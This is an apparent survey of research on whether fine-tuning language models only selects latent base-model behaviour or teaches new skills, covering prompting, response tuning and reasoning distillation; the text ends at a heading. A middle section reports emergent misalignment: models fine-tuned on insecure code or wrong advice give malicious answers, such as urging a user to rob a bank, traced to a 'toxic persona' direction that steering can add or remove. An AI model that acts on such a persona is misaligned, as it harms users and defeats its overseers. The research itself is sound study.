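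Lin and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 1,000 questions and found that 77.7 per cent of positions were unshifted and 14.5 per cent were marginal. Because the chat version had been through reinforcement learning as well as SFT, they also examined two pairs in which the tuned model had only been through SFT. They put the shifted share at 5 to 7 per cent across all three pairs.

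The shifted tokens mostly expressed style or caution, such as "However", "Here", "Thank", "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carried the content of an answer were mostly in unshifted positions. In one example, the base model ranked the answer, "Chihuahua", first once the response had begun in the tuned model's manner. Shifts were more common near the start of a response. From about the fifth token onwards, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

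The mixture account predicts this pattern. Many kinds of text could follow a bare question, but the text after "Thank you for asking! The" is almost certainly an answer. The base model then only has to continue that answer, and it already predicts text within answers well.

The percentages are less impressive than they look. Many tokens, such as the "of" in "the capital of France", count as unshifted whatever fine-tuning has done. A token's rank can also stay the same when its probability changes. In the invented example of the question about France, "Paris" at 0.27 is already the most likely token, so the position would count as unshifted even if SFT raised the probability to 0.99. And changing a few tokens can make a large difference. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the situation to chess, where a weak program may choose the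 same move as a strong one 95 per cent of the time, but working out which of the remaining moves to change, and how, may be very complicated.

### A prompt instead of training

Lin and colleagues next tried to get the same behaviour from base models without changing any weights. Their method, URIAL, puts a fixed 1,011-token text in front of every question. The text describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gives three example questions with answers. The researchers rewrote these answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a detailed list and a closing summary.

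GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses to 1,000 instructions on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth, engagement and safety, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores.

| Base model | Bare template | Fixed prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and reinforcement learning) |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and reinforcement learning) |

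The prompted base model fell slightly short of the tuned version in the first row and beat it in the other two. Much of the base model's score depended on the style of the prompt. With ordinary question-and-answer examples in place of URIAL's prompt, Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18. If a behaviour counts as already present whenever a suitable prompt can bring it out, the base models already had most of what these judges rewarded.

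A later paper, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, found that URIAL did worse than instruction fine-tuning on MT-Bench, an established benchmark for chat models, especially with more capable base models. Lin and colleagues had found the opposite, that prompting compares best when the base model is strong. Token-sampling parameters may explain part of the disagreement, since the later paper found them to be crucial. Adding more and better examples to the prompt narrowed the gap. A short prompt therefore recovers much of the effect of SFT, and the rest could come either from better selection of existing behaviour or from new behaviour learned during fine-tuning.

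In a more recent experiment, described in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a base model with 70 billion parameters writes the response, but a tuned model with 8 billion parameters supplies a single word wherever the base model's top token has a low probability. The paper reports that a few of these stylistic tokens were enough to make the base model's range of continuations as narrow as is typical of tuned models. The tuned model is much smaller than the base model, so its own abilities probably don't explain the change.

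### Training on responses without instructions

Instruction tuning could teach a model two separate things: what good responses look like, and which response belongs to which instruction. Hewitt and colleagues removed the second from the training data. They took LIMA's examples, now numbering 1,030, replaced every instruction with an empty string and fine-tuned base models on the responses alone. This is called *response tuning*. With $x$ for the instruction and $y$ for the response, the two losses for one example are

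$$\text{instruction tuning: } -\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\qquad\qquad \text{response tuning: } -\log p_\theta(y\mid \text{empty string})$$

No example in response tuning shows how $y$ depends on $x$, yet the model followed instructions. Hewitt and colleagues measured this with AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges pairs of responses, with a correction for length. Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3 per cent of comparisons (its *win rate*) against the same model after full instruction tuning. Equal models would each win 50 per cent. The untuned base model won 2.4 per cent.

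The researchers checked two ways the data might still have revealed the mapping. About a tenth of LIMA's responses begin by restating the question, which in effect puts an instruction back into the training text. When the researchers rewrote those openings, the win rate for a second base model, OLMo-7B-Feb2024, went from 43.7 to 43.3 per cent. The template's markers also contain the words "user" and "assistant", which could suggest a conversation. When the researchers replaced these words with "A" and "B", Llama-2-7B still had a win rate of 41.8 per cent.

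So where does the mapping come from? Let $R$ stand for the case in which the text continues with a good response of any kind. The probability of a particular good response is then

$$p(y\mid x)=p(R\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,R)$$

These are the two factors from the question about France, and a base model that almost never answers may still have an excellent second one. To examine the second factor alone, take a good response $y'$ written for a different instruction and divide:

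$$\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y'\mid x)}=\frac{p(y\mid x,R)}{p(y'\mid x,R)}$$

The first factor cancels. Hewitt and colleagues ran a test of this kind and found that instruction tuning did not improve the performance of either model they tested. They measured how often a model gives an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response taken from another instruction. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The base Llama-2-7B succeeded 80.4 per cent of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4 per cent. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5 and 74.3 per cent.

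The test probably understates both models' ability, because long responses tend to have a lower total probability than short ones, so a short wrong response can score higher than a long right one. The test is also easier than writing a response, since a model can tell a recipe from a tax question without being able to write a good recipe. The result therefore supports the claim that base models match responses to instructions, but it is weak evidence of how well they would write those responses.

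An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, ran a parallel study of response tuning with four base models and three data sets, and their evaluation included human judges. The judges found 82 to 98 per cent of the response-tuned models' answers acceptable, depending on the model and the data, compared with 86 to 99 per cent after full instruction tuning and 1 to 6 per cent for the untuned models. Even training on 1,000 passages from news articles, tidied up by GPT-4o, was enough for Llama-3.1-8B to answer varied instructions in a concise style like that of the articles.

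An and colleagues also added refusals to the training responses, without the unsafe requests that had prompted them. The resulting models refused unsafe requests far more often than models trained without refusals. Given more examples, they refused almost as often as models trained on both the requests and the refusals. They learned to refuse from the responses alone and applied this to the right requests, so they could already recognise unsafe requests before fine-tuning.

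Pairing instructions with responses did help the model follow detailed requirements. On a benchmark that breaks instructions into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 77 per cent of them after instruction tuning and 69 per cent after response tuning. One request was for a list of exam questions, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put the keywords before the questions and used commas.

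### Poems, arithmetic, chess and three rules

If responses alone are enough, fine-tuning may mainly teach the model what a good response looks like. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on data that are poor examples of how to respond to most prompts. They used five datasets, each with 374 to 1,000 examples of one kind of task, and kept prompts paired with their outputs. The win rates below are again against the same base model after instruction tuning on LIMA's data.

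| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Training on LIMA's responses only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Training on school arithmetic problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Training on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Training on short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Training on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Training on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | – |

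A model fine-tuned only on poems wrote ordinary prose when someone asked for information. The fine-tuning data still affected the format of some answers. The model trained on arithmetic problems tended to end its answers with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did, and it used their full format when a prompt closely resembled those problems. The model trained on recipes began an answer about the names of US states with a hyphen, as if listing ingredients.

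Under the selection view, the explanation would be that in every poem example, the text after the marker does what the text before it asks, and the model generalizes this feature more widely than it does the verse. Chess is an exception that any explanation has to cover, because models trained on chess games answered almost everything with more chess. Hewitt and colleagues speculate that chess openings are so predictable that the first few tokens commit the model to a game. The chess prompts also contained only two players' ratings, so they never asked for anything in words. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

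The last row of the table tests how simple the change from base model to instruction follower can be. Hewitt and colleagues wrote a score $r(w)$ for each possible next token $w$ by hand and combined it with the base model's probability:

$$p(w\mid\text{text so far})\;\propto\;p_{\text{base}}(w\mid\text{text so far})\;e^{\,r(w)}$$

One rule raises the score of the end marker as the response gets longer, by 15 points over 250 tokens. Another subtracts 1.5 from the score of every word already used, which multiplies its weight by 0.22. The third changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For example, it changes the score of "I" by $-5$, which divides its weight by about 150, because base models often began with "I" when they wrongly refused a request.

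These rules raised the win rate of Llama-2-7B from 2.4 to 24.4 per cent, although none of them contains information about how to answer a particular instruction. All the content of the responses must therefore have come from the base model. Removing the rule for the end marker lowered the win rate to 10.4 per cent, and removing either of the others lowered it to 14.3 or 16.3 per cent. However, the researchers tuned the rules on a separate set of instructions, and the responses were far from excellent. Of the three unselected examples they print, they consider only one really good.

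### Instruction data in the pre-training text

A simpler explanation for all these results is that the base models had already seen instruction data in pre-training. By 2024 it was becoming common for developers to include it. A model trained on such data has already been through something like SFT, so a few rules or poems could plausibly bring the effects back. Meta does not disclose Llama 2's training data, so nobody outside the company can rule this out for Llama-2-7B.

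Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo-7B-Feb2024 for this reason. It is a weaker model with open training data, and its developers did not intentionally add any instruction data. Response tuning brought it to 43.7 per cent, almost the same as Llama. An and colleagues also repeated their main test on OLMo-7B. They argue that their other base models would have responded better before tuning if text in the chat template had been common in pre-training. This argument is weaker, because a corpus could contain many instructions in some other format.

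The check rules out deliberately added instruction data, but it can't rule out instructions and answers that occur naturally on the web. This is compatible with the selection view, because fine-tuning would have nothing to select if pre-training text contained no such examples. An and colleagues suggest that models learn how to respond to instructions from places like the question threads on Stack Exchange.

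The results are harder to apply to newer models. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 were both trained on curated data between the main pre-training run and SFT, so response tuning on their final base models would be weaker evidence about what a model can learn from ordinary web text.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained security vulnerabilities. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues counted misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

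In the control experiment, the responses contained the same vulnerable code, but the user asked for it as material for a security course. Models trained on these examples showed little of the broad misalignment. The loss covered nearly the same response tokens in both cases, but the changed request altered what those responses implied about the character of whoever wrote them.

Bayes' rule may explain why this matters. A malicious or reckless programmer is more likely than a careful one to hand over vulnerable code without a warning, so each of the 6,000 examples is evidence that the writer is malicious or reckless. If a model represents the writer's character separately from the topic, giving more weight to a malicious character lowers the loss on the code and also changes the model's answers to questions on other topics. A teacher would also supply vulnerable code if asked for it, so the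 examples from the security course aren't evidence of bad character. SFT doesn't calculate Bayes' rule, but gradient descent could have a similar effect if the network has an internal direction that corresponds to such a character, or *persona*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such directions in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that broad misalignment could arise without training on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers. Training on incorrect answers in any of these fields produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. The model trained on bad car advice advised a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. A version of GPT-4o without safety training responded to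 the fine-tuning in much the same way.

They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many directions, few of which are active at once. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pre-training data and recorded which of its 2.1 million directions became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. Then they added or subtracted the directions whose activity rose most while the model was running. One direction, which they named the "toxic persona", had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples was also enough to suppress the misalignment caused by the insecure code.

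The speed of this reversal supports the selection view, since a model that had lost its good behaviour would need more than 200 examples to learn it again. But these experiments don't show whether the persona was ready for use before the harmful training or whether that training built a new link between bad code and bad advice.

Nadaf provides the strongest causal test of this point so far. He had the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same responses twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as careful. From the difference in the model's internal activity, he identified a small set of directions before any harmful training. He then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing these directions from its activity at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions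 to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

These effects are large, but they come from one model. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so they affect more than its spread from one topic to others. Betley's control did not reproduce in the judged answers. Nadaf's models trained on insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers, and those trained on the educational version gave 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. He did find the expected difference in the first training step, where insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the educational version did, but harmless chat data pushed it further than either.

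Nadaf leaves open whether the persona came from pre-training, because Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had already been through instruction tuning. Two other studies bear on that question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the internal activity that particular questions caused in a model before harmful fine-tuning to predict how badly it would answer them afterwards. This worked even with activity from the pre-trained model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found directions in four open models that could cause misalignment in up to 62 per cent of answers. They searched a million web documents from an open pre-training corpus for text related to these directions and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

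Developers may not be able to prevent the problem by adjusting the pre-training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports on four models with different pre-training data, including one with filtered data and one with extra examples of aligned behaviour. All four became misaligned after each of three kinds of harmful fine-tuning. This counts against the persona explanation if the filtered data contained no material for a malicious character. But if villains are as common in ordinary text as Vetter and colleagues' search suggests, removing them would require a much more drastic filter.

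### Preferred answers and correct answers

Apart from the studies of misalignment, most of the evidence for the selection view comes from human or AI judges who compare or rate responses. Such judges can reward a confident tone and a tidy list even when the content is wrong. When Hewitt and colleagues asked their narrowly tuned models how US states got their names, two of the models followed the instruction but gave false explanations, one that Kentucky was named after a Colonel James Kent and the other that Arizona was named after the Arizona River.

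Win rates also depend on the opponent. Response tuning's 43.3 per cent win rate is against a modest assistant, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about a thousand examples.

An and colleagues measured accuracy separately, on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, reasoning and mathematics. The tuned models in the table were trained on Alpaca.

| Model | Acceptable responses, by human judgement | Average accuracy |
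|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | 5% | 59.87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, response tuning | 97% | 54.05% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction tuning | 99% | 56.24% |
| Gemma-2-9B, untuned | 6% | 64.92% |
| Gemma-2-9B, response tuning | 96% | 61.08% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction tuning | 98% | 60.48% |

Tuning turned almost useless responses into acceptable ones, while average accuracy fell by about 4 to 6 points. On the school mathematics benchmark, the instruction-tuned Llama dropped from 55.72 to 51.02 per cent. For these data sets, this is good evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the models became much better assistants without becoming more capable.

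But Alpaca is a general collection of requests, not designed to improve mathematics. Results from such a dataset can show that fine-tuning can produce an assistant without adding ability. Whether fine-tuning can add ability is a separate question. Critics of the hypothesis have argued from accuracy instead of preference. They argue that if the base model already had a capability, a few examples should be enough to reach the best possible score on a task, and more data should bring no further gain.

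## The view that fine-tuning teaches new skills

Researchers can test the critics' argument on a benchmark. If fine-tuning teaches a skill, accuracy should keep rising as long as there is more to learn from the examples, instead of levelling off after the first few.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, ran this check on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They argue that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

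### Accuracy against the number of examples

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one task at a time. For mathematics they used 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. They had 2,700 examples for multi-step questions, such as which government post the actress in a certain film role later held, where the model must first name the actress. They also used 10,000 programming examples and two sets for instruction following, one of 5,000 examples and one of 15,000. For each task they trained separate copies of a model on 100 examples, 500, 1,000 and so on, and measured accuracy on other problems. (A further experiment, on recent news events, concerns facts and not skills.)

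Accuracy rose roughly as a power law. With $D$ for the number of examples and $P$ for accuracy in per cent, the fitted curves have the form

$$P=a\,D^{1/b}$$

For Llama-3-8B on mathematics, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66. The curve gives 48 per cent at 1,000 examples, where the measured accuracy was 46.5, and 62 per cent at 7,500. Ten times as many examples multiply accuracy by $10^{1/7.66}$, or 1.35. The same calculation for the other small models and tasks gives these relative gains:

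| Relative gain from ten times the data | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35% | 59% | 52% |
| Multi-step questions | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Programming | 10% | 14% | 38% |
| Instruction following, demanding prompts | 21% | 28% | 26% |
| Instruction following, general prompts | 12% | 16% | 17% |

The power law can't hold indefinitely, because the mathematics curve for Llama-3-8B would pass 100 per cent at about 280,000 examples. Each fit also rests on only a handful of data sizes, so other slowly rising curves might fit equally well. But the argument depends only on accuracy continuing to rise well after the model has learned the format, which it did on mathematics. The trend also appeared on GSM1k, a separate set of similar problems, so leaked test questions probably don't explain it.

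To find out what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the wrong answers Llama-3 models gave before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. The expected format was a chain of sub-questions with answers, followed by a final result. Format errors fell sharply within the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling.

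The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts the early drop in format errors. The later decline in reasoning errors is the evidence that fine-tuning teaches new skills. Raghavendra and colleagues also report that the total number of mistakes tracks reasoning errors very closely, with an $r^2$ of 0.98 for mathematics. This correlation adds little evidence, because once a model has the format right, a wrong answer almost has to contain a slip in reasoning or arithmetic.

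The results also depend heavily on the base model. According to the fitted curves, 1,000 mathematics examples bring Llama-2-7B to about 15 per cent and Llama-2-70B to about 61 per cent. Better base models scored higher at every data size. If SFT teaches mathematics, it teaches far more to a model with better pre-training.

### When the judge prefers the wrong answer

Raghavendra and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task itself. They measured accuracy and then had GPT-4o choose between the two models' responses, using the judging prompt from LIMA.

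| | LIMA examples | Task examples | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | 14.7% | 46.5% | – |
| Mathematics, preferred by the judge | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| Multi-step questions, accuracy | 21% | 36% | – |
| Multi-step questions, preferred by the judge | 20% | 57% | 23% |

On mathematics, the judge preferred the LIMA model's response on 84.4 per cent of problems, although the model answered only 14.7 per cent correctly. If the judge saw the same responses that were scored for accuracy, the LIMA model won with a wrong answer on at least 69.7 per cent of problems.

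Many of the LIMA model's wins could have come against another wrong answer, but on at least 16.2 per cent of all problems the judge chose its wrong answer over a right one. The task model was right on 46.5 per cent of problems and the LIMA model on 14.7 per cent, so only the task model was right on at least $46.5-14.7=31.8$ per cent. The judge failed to prefer the LIMA model on only 15.6 per cent, which leaves at least $31.8-15.6=16.2$ per cent where it preferred the wrong answer.

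The likely reason is style. A model trained on GSM8K writes terse sub-questions and a number after four hash signs, while a model trained on LIMA's data writes chatbot-style explanations. On the multi-step questions, the judge's preference agreed with accuracy, so win rates don't always mislead. But they are a reliable measure of a skill only if someone has checked them against correct answers on that kind of task.

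This weakens some of the evidence for the selection view. LIMA's plateau was measured by ChatGPT's grades for helpfulness, and part of the evidence from response tuning consists of win rates. Neither reliably shows whether a model was still improving at mathematics. The finding that a base model can be made into a passable assistant with little fine-tuning still holds, because that is what the grades and win rates measured.

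Selection can still explain why the two training sets gave such different accuracy. LIMA's examples make chat answers more likely, while GSM8K's make worked solutions more likely. Both models may have started with the same mathematical ability, and only one may have learned to use it. The accuracy gap at 1,000 examples is therefore weaker evidence that fine-tuning teaches new skills than the further rise between 1,000 and 7,500 examples.

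### A thousand reasoning traces or a million

Since late 2024, developers have released *reasoning models*, which write out long solutions, often checking and correcting their work, before they answer. Fine-tuning another model on these solutions, or *traces*, is ordinary SFT with much longer responses. It is a form of *distillation*, because a student model learns from a teacher model's output. In 2025, three teams used it to make large gains on difficult mathematics, and people on both sides of the argument have since cited the results.

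Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, started with tens of millions of problems, discarded those that existing models could easily solve, and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 problems. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained the same model on 1,000 questions with traces from a Google reasoning model, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, trained the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on far more data, using 1.2 million examples with QwQ-32B as the teacher.

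| Fine-tuned model | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO, 32B | 817 | 16.5 → 57.1% | 79.4 → 94.8% | 48.0 → 66.7% |
| s1, 32B | 1,000 | 26.7 → 50.0% | 84.0 → 92.6% | 49.0 → 56.6% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 90.0% | 53.7% |

AIME is an American invitational competition for strong secondary-school students, MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA is a set of postgraduate-level science questions. Arrows run from the score before fine-tuning to the score after. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The two teams' starting scores for the same 32-billion-parameter model differ by about three problems, so small differences in the AIME column mean little.

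Muennighoff and colleagues improved the model's results further without more training. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, their software suppressed the end marker and added "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. This raised the AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7 per cent.

#### The case for selection

Both small-data teams explain their results by selection. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model could already reason after pre-training on trillions of tokens, and that fine-tuning "just activates" this ability. Ye and colleagues hypothesize that the model must have the relevant knowledge from pre-training, and that the examples must show it how to use that knowledge at length. They point to how much mathematics developers now include in training data. By their count, Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, while all of Llama 2's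 training data came to 1.8 trillion.

Their best evidence comes from fine-tuning an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as the newer model, but its pre-training data were weaker in mathematics and code. After fine-tuning, it scored 10.0 per cent on AIME and 60.4 per cent on MATH500. The older model presumably started lower, so comparing gains is fairer than comparing final scores. Since its starting score can't have been below zero, it gained at most 10 points on AIME, while the newer model gained about 41, at least four times as much.

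This fits the selection view well, with one complication. The starting models were not base models. Both had already been through SFT and other post-training, and the newer model's preparation may have been better there too. The experiment shows that something before the 817 examples mattered a great deal, without showing that it was all pre-training. (Reasoning data placed in pre-training itself would blur the line further.)

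Other results suggest that these small sets work by showing the model a certain way of solving problems:

- Ye and colleagues took 500 problems and trained on solutions of five quality levels. The best solutions, which explained each step and checked it, led to scores about 15 points higher on AIME than the worst.
- In another experiment, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions to three sets of 500 problems. Training on the hardest set gave 51.5 per cent on AIME, about 16 points more than the result it was compared with.
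- Training the same starting model on 100,000 examples from a less selective collection, NuminaMath, lowered its average over ten benchmarks from 49.9 to 32.3 per cent.
- Only 53.6 per cent of the traces in the s1 training set reached a correct answer, by the judgement of the grading model.

The NuminaMath result makes more sense if the model already had better ways of solving problems and the new data made worse ones more likely. The result would be strange if SFT added mathematical skill in proportion to the number of examples.

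#### The case for teaching

Guha and colleagues' results look quite different. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a training set and found that accuracy kept rising as they increased the data from 316 to 31,600 examples. At comparable dataset sizes, the same 7-billion-parameter starting model also did better when trained on their data than on the LIMO set or a revised s1 set. Models trained on successive versions of the full training set got the following scores.

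| Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% | 31.8% | 27.4% |
| 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% | 44.1% | 38.8% |
| 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% | 53.7% | 64.5% |

If the pre-trained model already had all these skills and needed only a thousand good examples to show them, it is hard to see why 114,000 examples would leave so much room for improvement on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

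But the datasets in the table differ in more than size. The last step adds only a fifth more data yet raises the AIME 2025 score by nearly 15 points, so better questions and a different teacher must account for much of the gain. Guha and colleagues also found that training on up to sixteen answers to the same question helped about as much as adding new questions, and that removing wrong answers didn't help. The second finding, like the faulty traces in s1, suggests that how a solution proceeds matters more than whether its final answer is correct.

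The case for a plateau at 1,000 examples is also weaker than it looks. Muennighoff and colleagues trained on all 59,000 of their candidate examples and got 53.3 per cent on AIME, against 50.0 for the selected thousand. The difference isn't significant, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so training on the full set could still be much better. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, which they include in their comparison, scored 72.6 per cent after SFT on 800,000 examples. They leave open whether a thousand examples could ever reach that score.

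Counting examples also understates the size of these sets. Ye and colleagues allowed sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, so their 817 examples could contain as many as 13 million tokens, compared with about 750,000 in LIMA's 1,000 examples. A model can learn from each of the many steps in a long solution.

The two sets of results are compatible. A 32-billion-parameter model with a strong mathematical background may need few examples to start writing long, careful solutions, while a 7-billion-parameter model may have to learn some of the steps as well. Separating these explanations would require varying model size, data size and data quality independently, and none of these experiments does that.

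### Corrupted reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested how little the correctness of the traces matters by deliberately adding errors to them. They used the GSM8K problems and the base model OLMo-2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. After SFT they applied reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight solutions to each problem.

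They first sorted the mistakes in 601 wrong answers from a trial run into six types, including miscalculation, a forgotten step and a number with no source. A program then inserted one type of mistake into the first or last equation of a correct solution and carried the error through any equations that followed. In some data sets both the reasoning and the final answer were wrong, and in others only one of them was. The share of corrupted examples ranged from 10 to 100 per cent. Including one clean set, there were 361 versions of the training data.

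A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right.

| Training data for SFT | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No SFT | – | 35.00% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| Corrupted solutions only, average | 13.80% | about 60% |
| Eight sums with wrong results | – | 69.30% |

For the last row, Misra and colleagues wrote three-line examples that had the right markers and layout but nonsensical arithmetic, such as 655 + 115 = 26. Eight of these examples prepared the model for reinforcement learning better than thousands of correct solutions did. Across all the versions, accuracy after SFT had almost no correlation with accuracy after reinforcement learning. They conclude that SFT supplies the form of reasoning and reinforcement learning supplies the function.

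The results in the middle column don't support the first half of that conclusion as stated. If SFT had taught only form, corrupted solutions should have worked as well as correct ones, because both had the same layout. Instead, accuracy fell by 30 points on average, and to nearly zero in the worst version. SFT also taught the content of the examples, including errors that reinforcement learning then removed. Part of the drop may be due only to the last line, because accuracy fell most when correct reasoning was followed by a wrong final answer.

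The scoring also rewarded format, because an answer counted only if it followed four hash signs in exactly the required pattern. The model without SFT wrote poorly formatted solutions, so its score of 35 per cent may partly reflect marks lost for layout. Eight correct sums led to a score of 60.93 per cent, over 8 points less than eight incorrect ones. There is no obvious reason why wrong arithmetic should be better, so random variation between runs is a plausible explanation.

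These results come from one small model and one set of school problems. Misra and colleagues expect larger models to need even less guidance on form, but have not tested this. If a model never finds a right answer to harder problems, reinforcement learning has no correct solutions to reinforce, and good solutions in the SFT data might matter much more.

### Latent skill or new skill

Supporters of the selection view reply that accuracy can rise during fine-tuning without the model learning a new skill. A base model may already solve a problem occasionally, and fine-tuning could raise its accuracy by making that rare success frequent.

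Small changes in the reliability of each step can have large effects on the accuracy of long solutions. Suppose a problem takes eight steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8. It will solve the problem $0.8^8$, or 17 per cent, of the time. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.95, the model will solve it 66 per cent of the time. Its accuracy has nearly quadrupled, even though it could already take every step before training. More examples could keep improving reliability for a long time, so a smooth rise of the kind that Raghavendra and colleagues found doesn't show whether fine-tuning taught the model new skills.

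Their experiment is particularly open to this reply because they tested every model without worked examples in the prompt. A low starting score therefore shows how the base model handled a bare question, but is little evidence of the best it could do. In An and colleagues' tests, the untuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.72 per cent on school mathematics, higher than the 46.5 per cent Llama-3-8B scored after 1,000 training examples, although Llama-3.1-8B is a slightly later model and the set-up was different.

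#### Giving the base model many attempts

A natural way to look for latent skill is to let the base model try each problem many times. The measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If the chance of success on problem $i$ is $q_i$ per attempt, and there are $N$ problems, its expected value is

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-q_i)^k\right]$$

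With $k=1$ this is ordinary accuracy. A problem that the model solves one time in ten contributes 0.1 to the sum at $k=1$ and 0.999 at $k=64$, while a problem that it never solves contributes nothing at any $k$.

The simplest version of the test compares many attempts by the base model with a single attempt by the tuned model. If the tuned model still solves more problems, it is solving some that the base model didn't solve in that many attempts. If the base model catches up, that doesn't prove that fine-tuning taught no new skills, as an invented set of 100 problems shows.

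| Model | Chance of success per attempt | One attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.25 on 60 problems, 0 on 40 | 15% | 60% |
| Tuned, more reliable | 0.9 on the same 60, 0 on 40 | 54% | 60% |
| Tuned, with new skill | 0.7 on the same 60, 0.6 on 20 others, 0 on 20 | 54% | 80% |

The base model scores 60 per cent with 64 attempts, which is higher than the 54 per cent either tuned model scores with one. Only in the last column can we see that one of the tuned models has learned to solve 20 new problems. A fair test therefore gives the base and tuned models the same large number of attempts.

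Even then, lucky guesses are a problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly would have a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Lucky guesses are less of a problem in programming, because code is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by chance. With enough attempts, even random tokens would produce a correct proof, so the result always depends on how many attempts seem reasonable.

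A high pass@k also doesn't mean that the base model is useful, because a person or program must still pick out the right answer. Majority voting avoids this by taking the most common answer, but it can miss a latent skill, since a right answer that turns up one time in ten may lose the vote. Muennighoff and colleagues found that their starting model could not match s1 even with majority voting over 64 attempts. This shows that s1 is better in practice, but it is little evidence about whether those 64 attempts included right answers.

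In Misra and colleagues' experiment, giving the models more attempts removed most of the apparent difference in skill. The score of the model trained by reinforcement learning without SFT rose from 35.00 per cent with two attempts to 80.1 per cent with 32. With 32 attempts, the versions that started from SFT were less than 10 points ahead. Much of SFT's contribution was to make the models more reliable, including in their formatting.

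#### What the test finds for SFT

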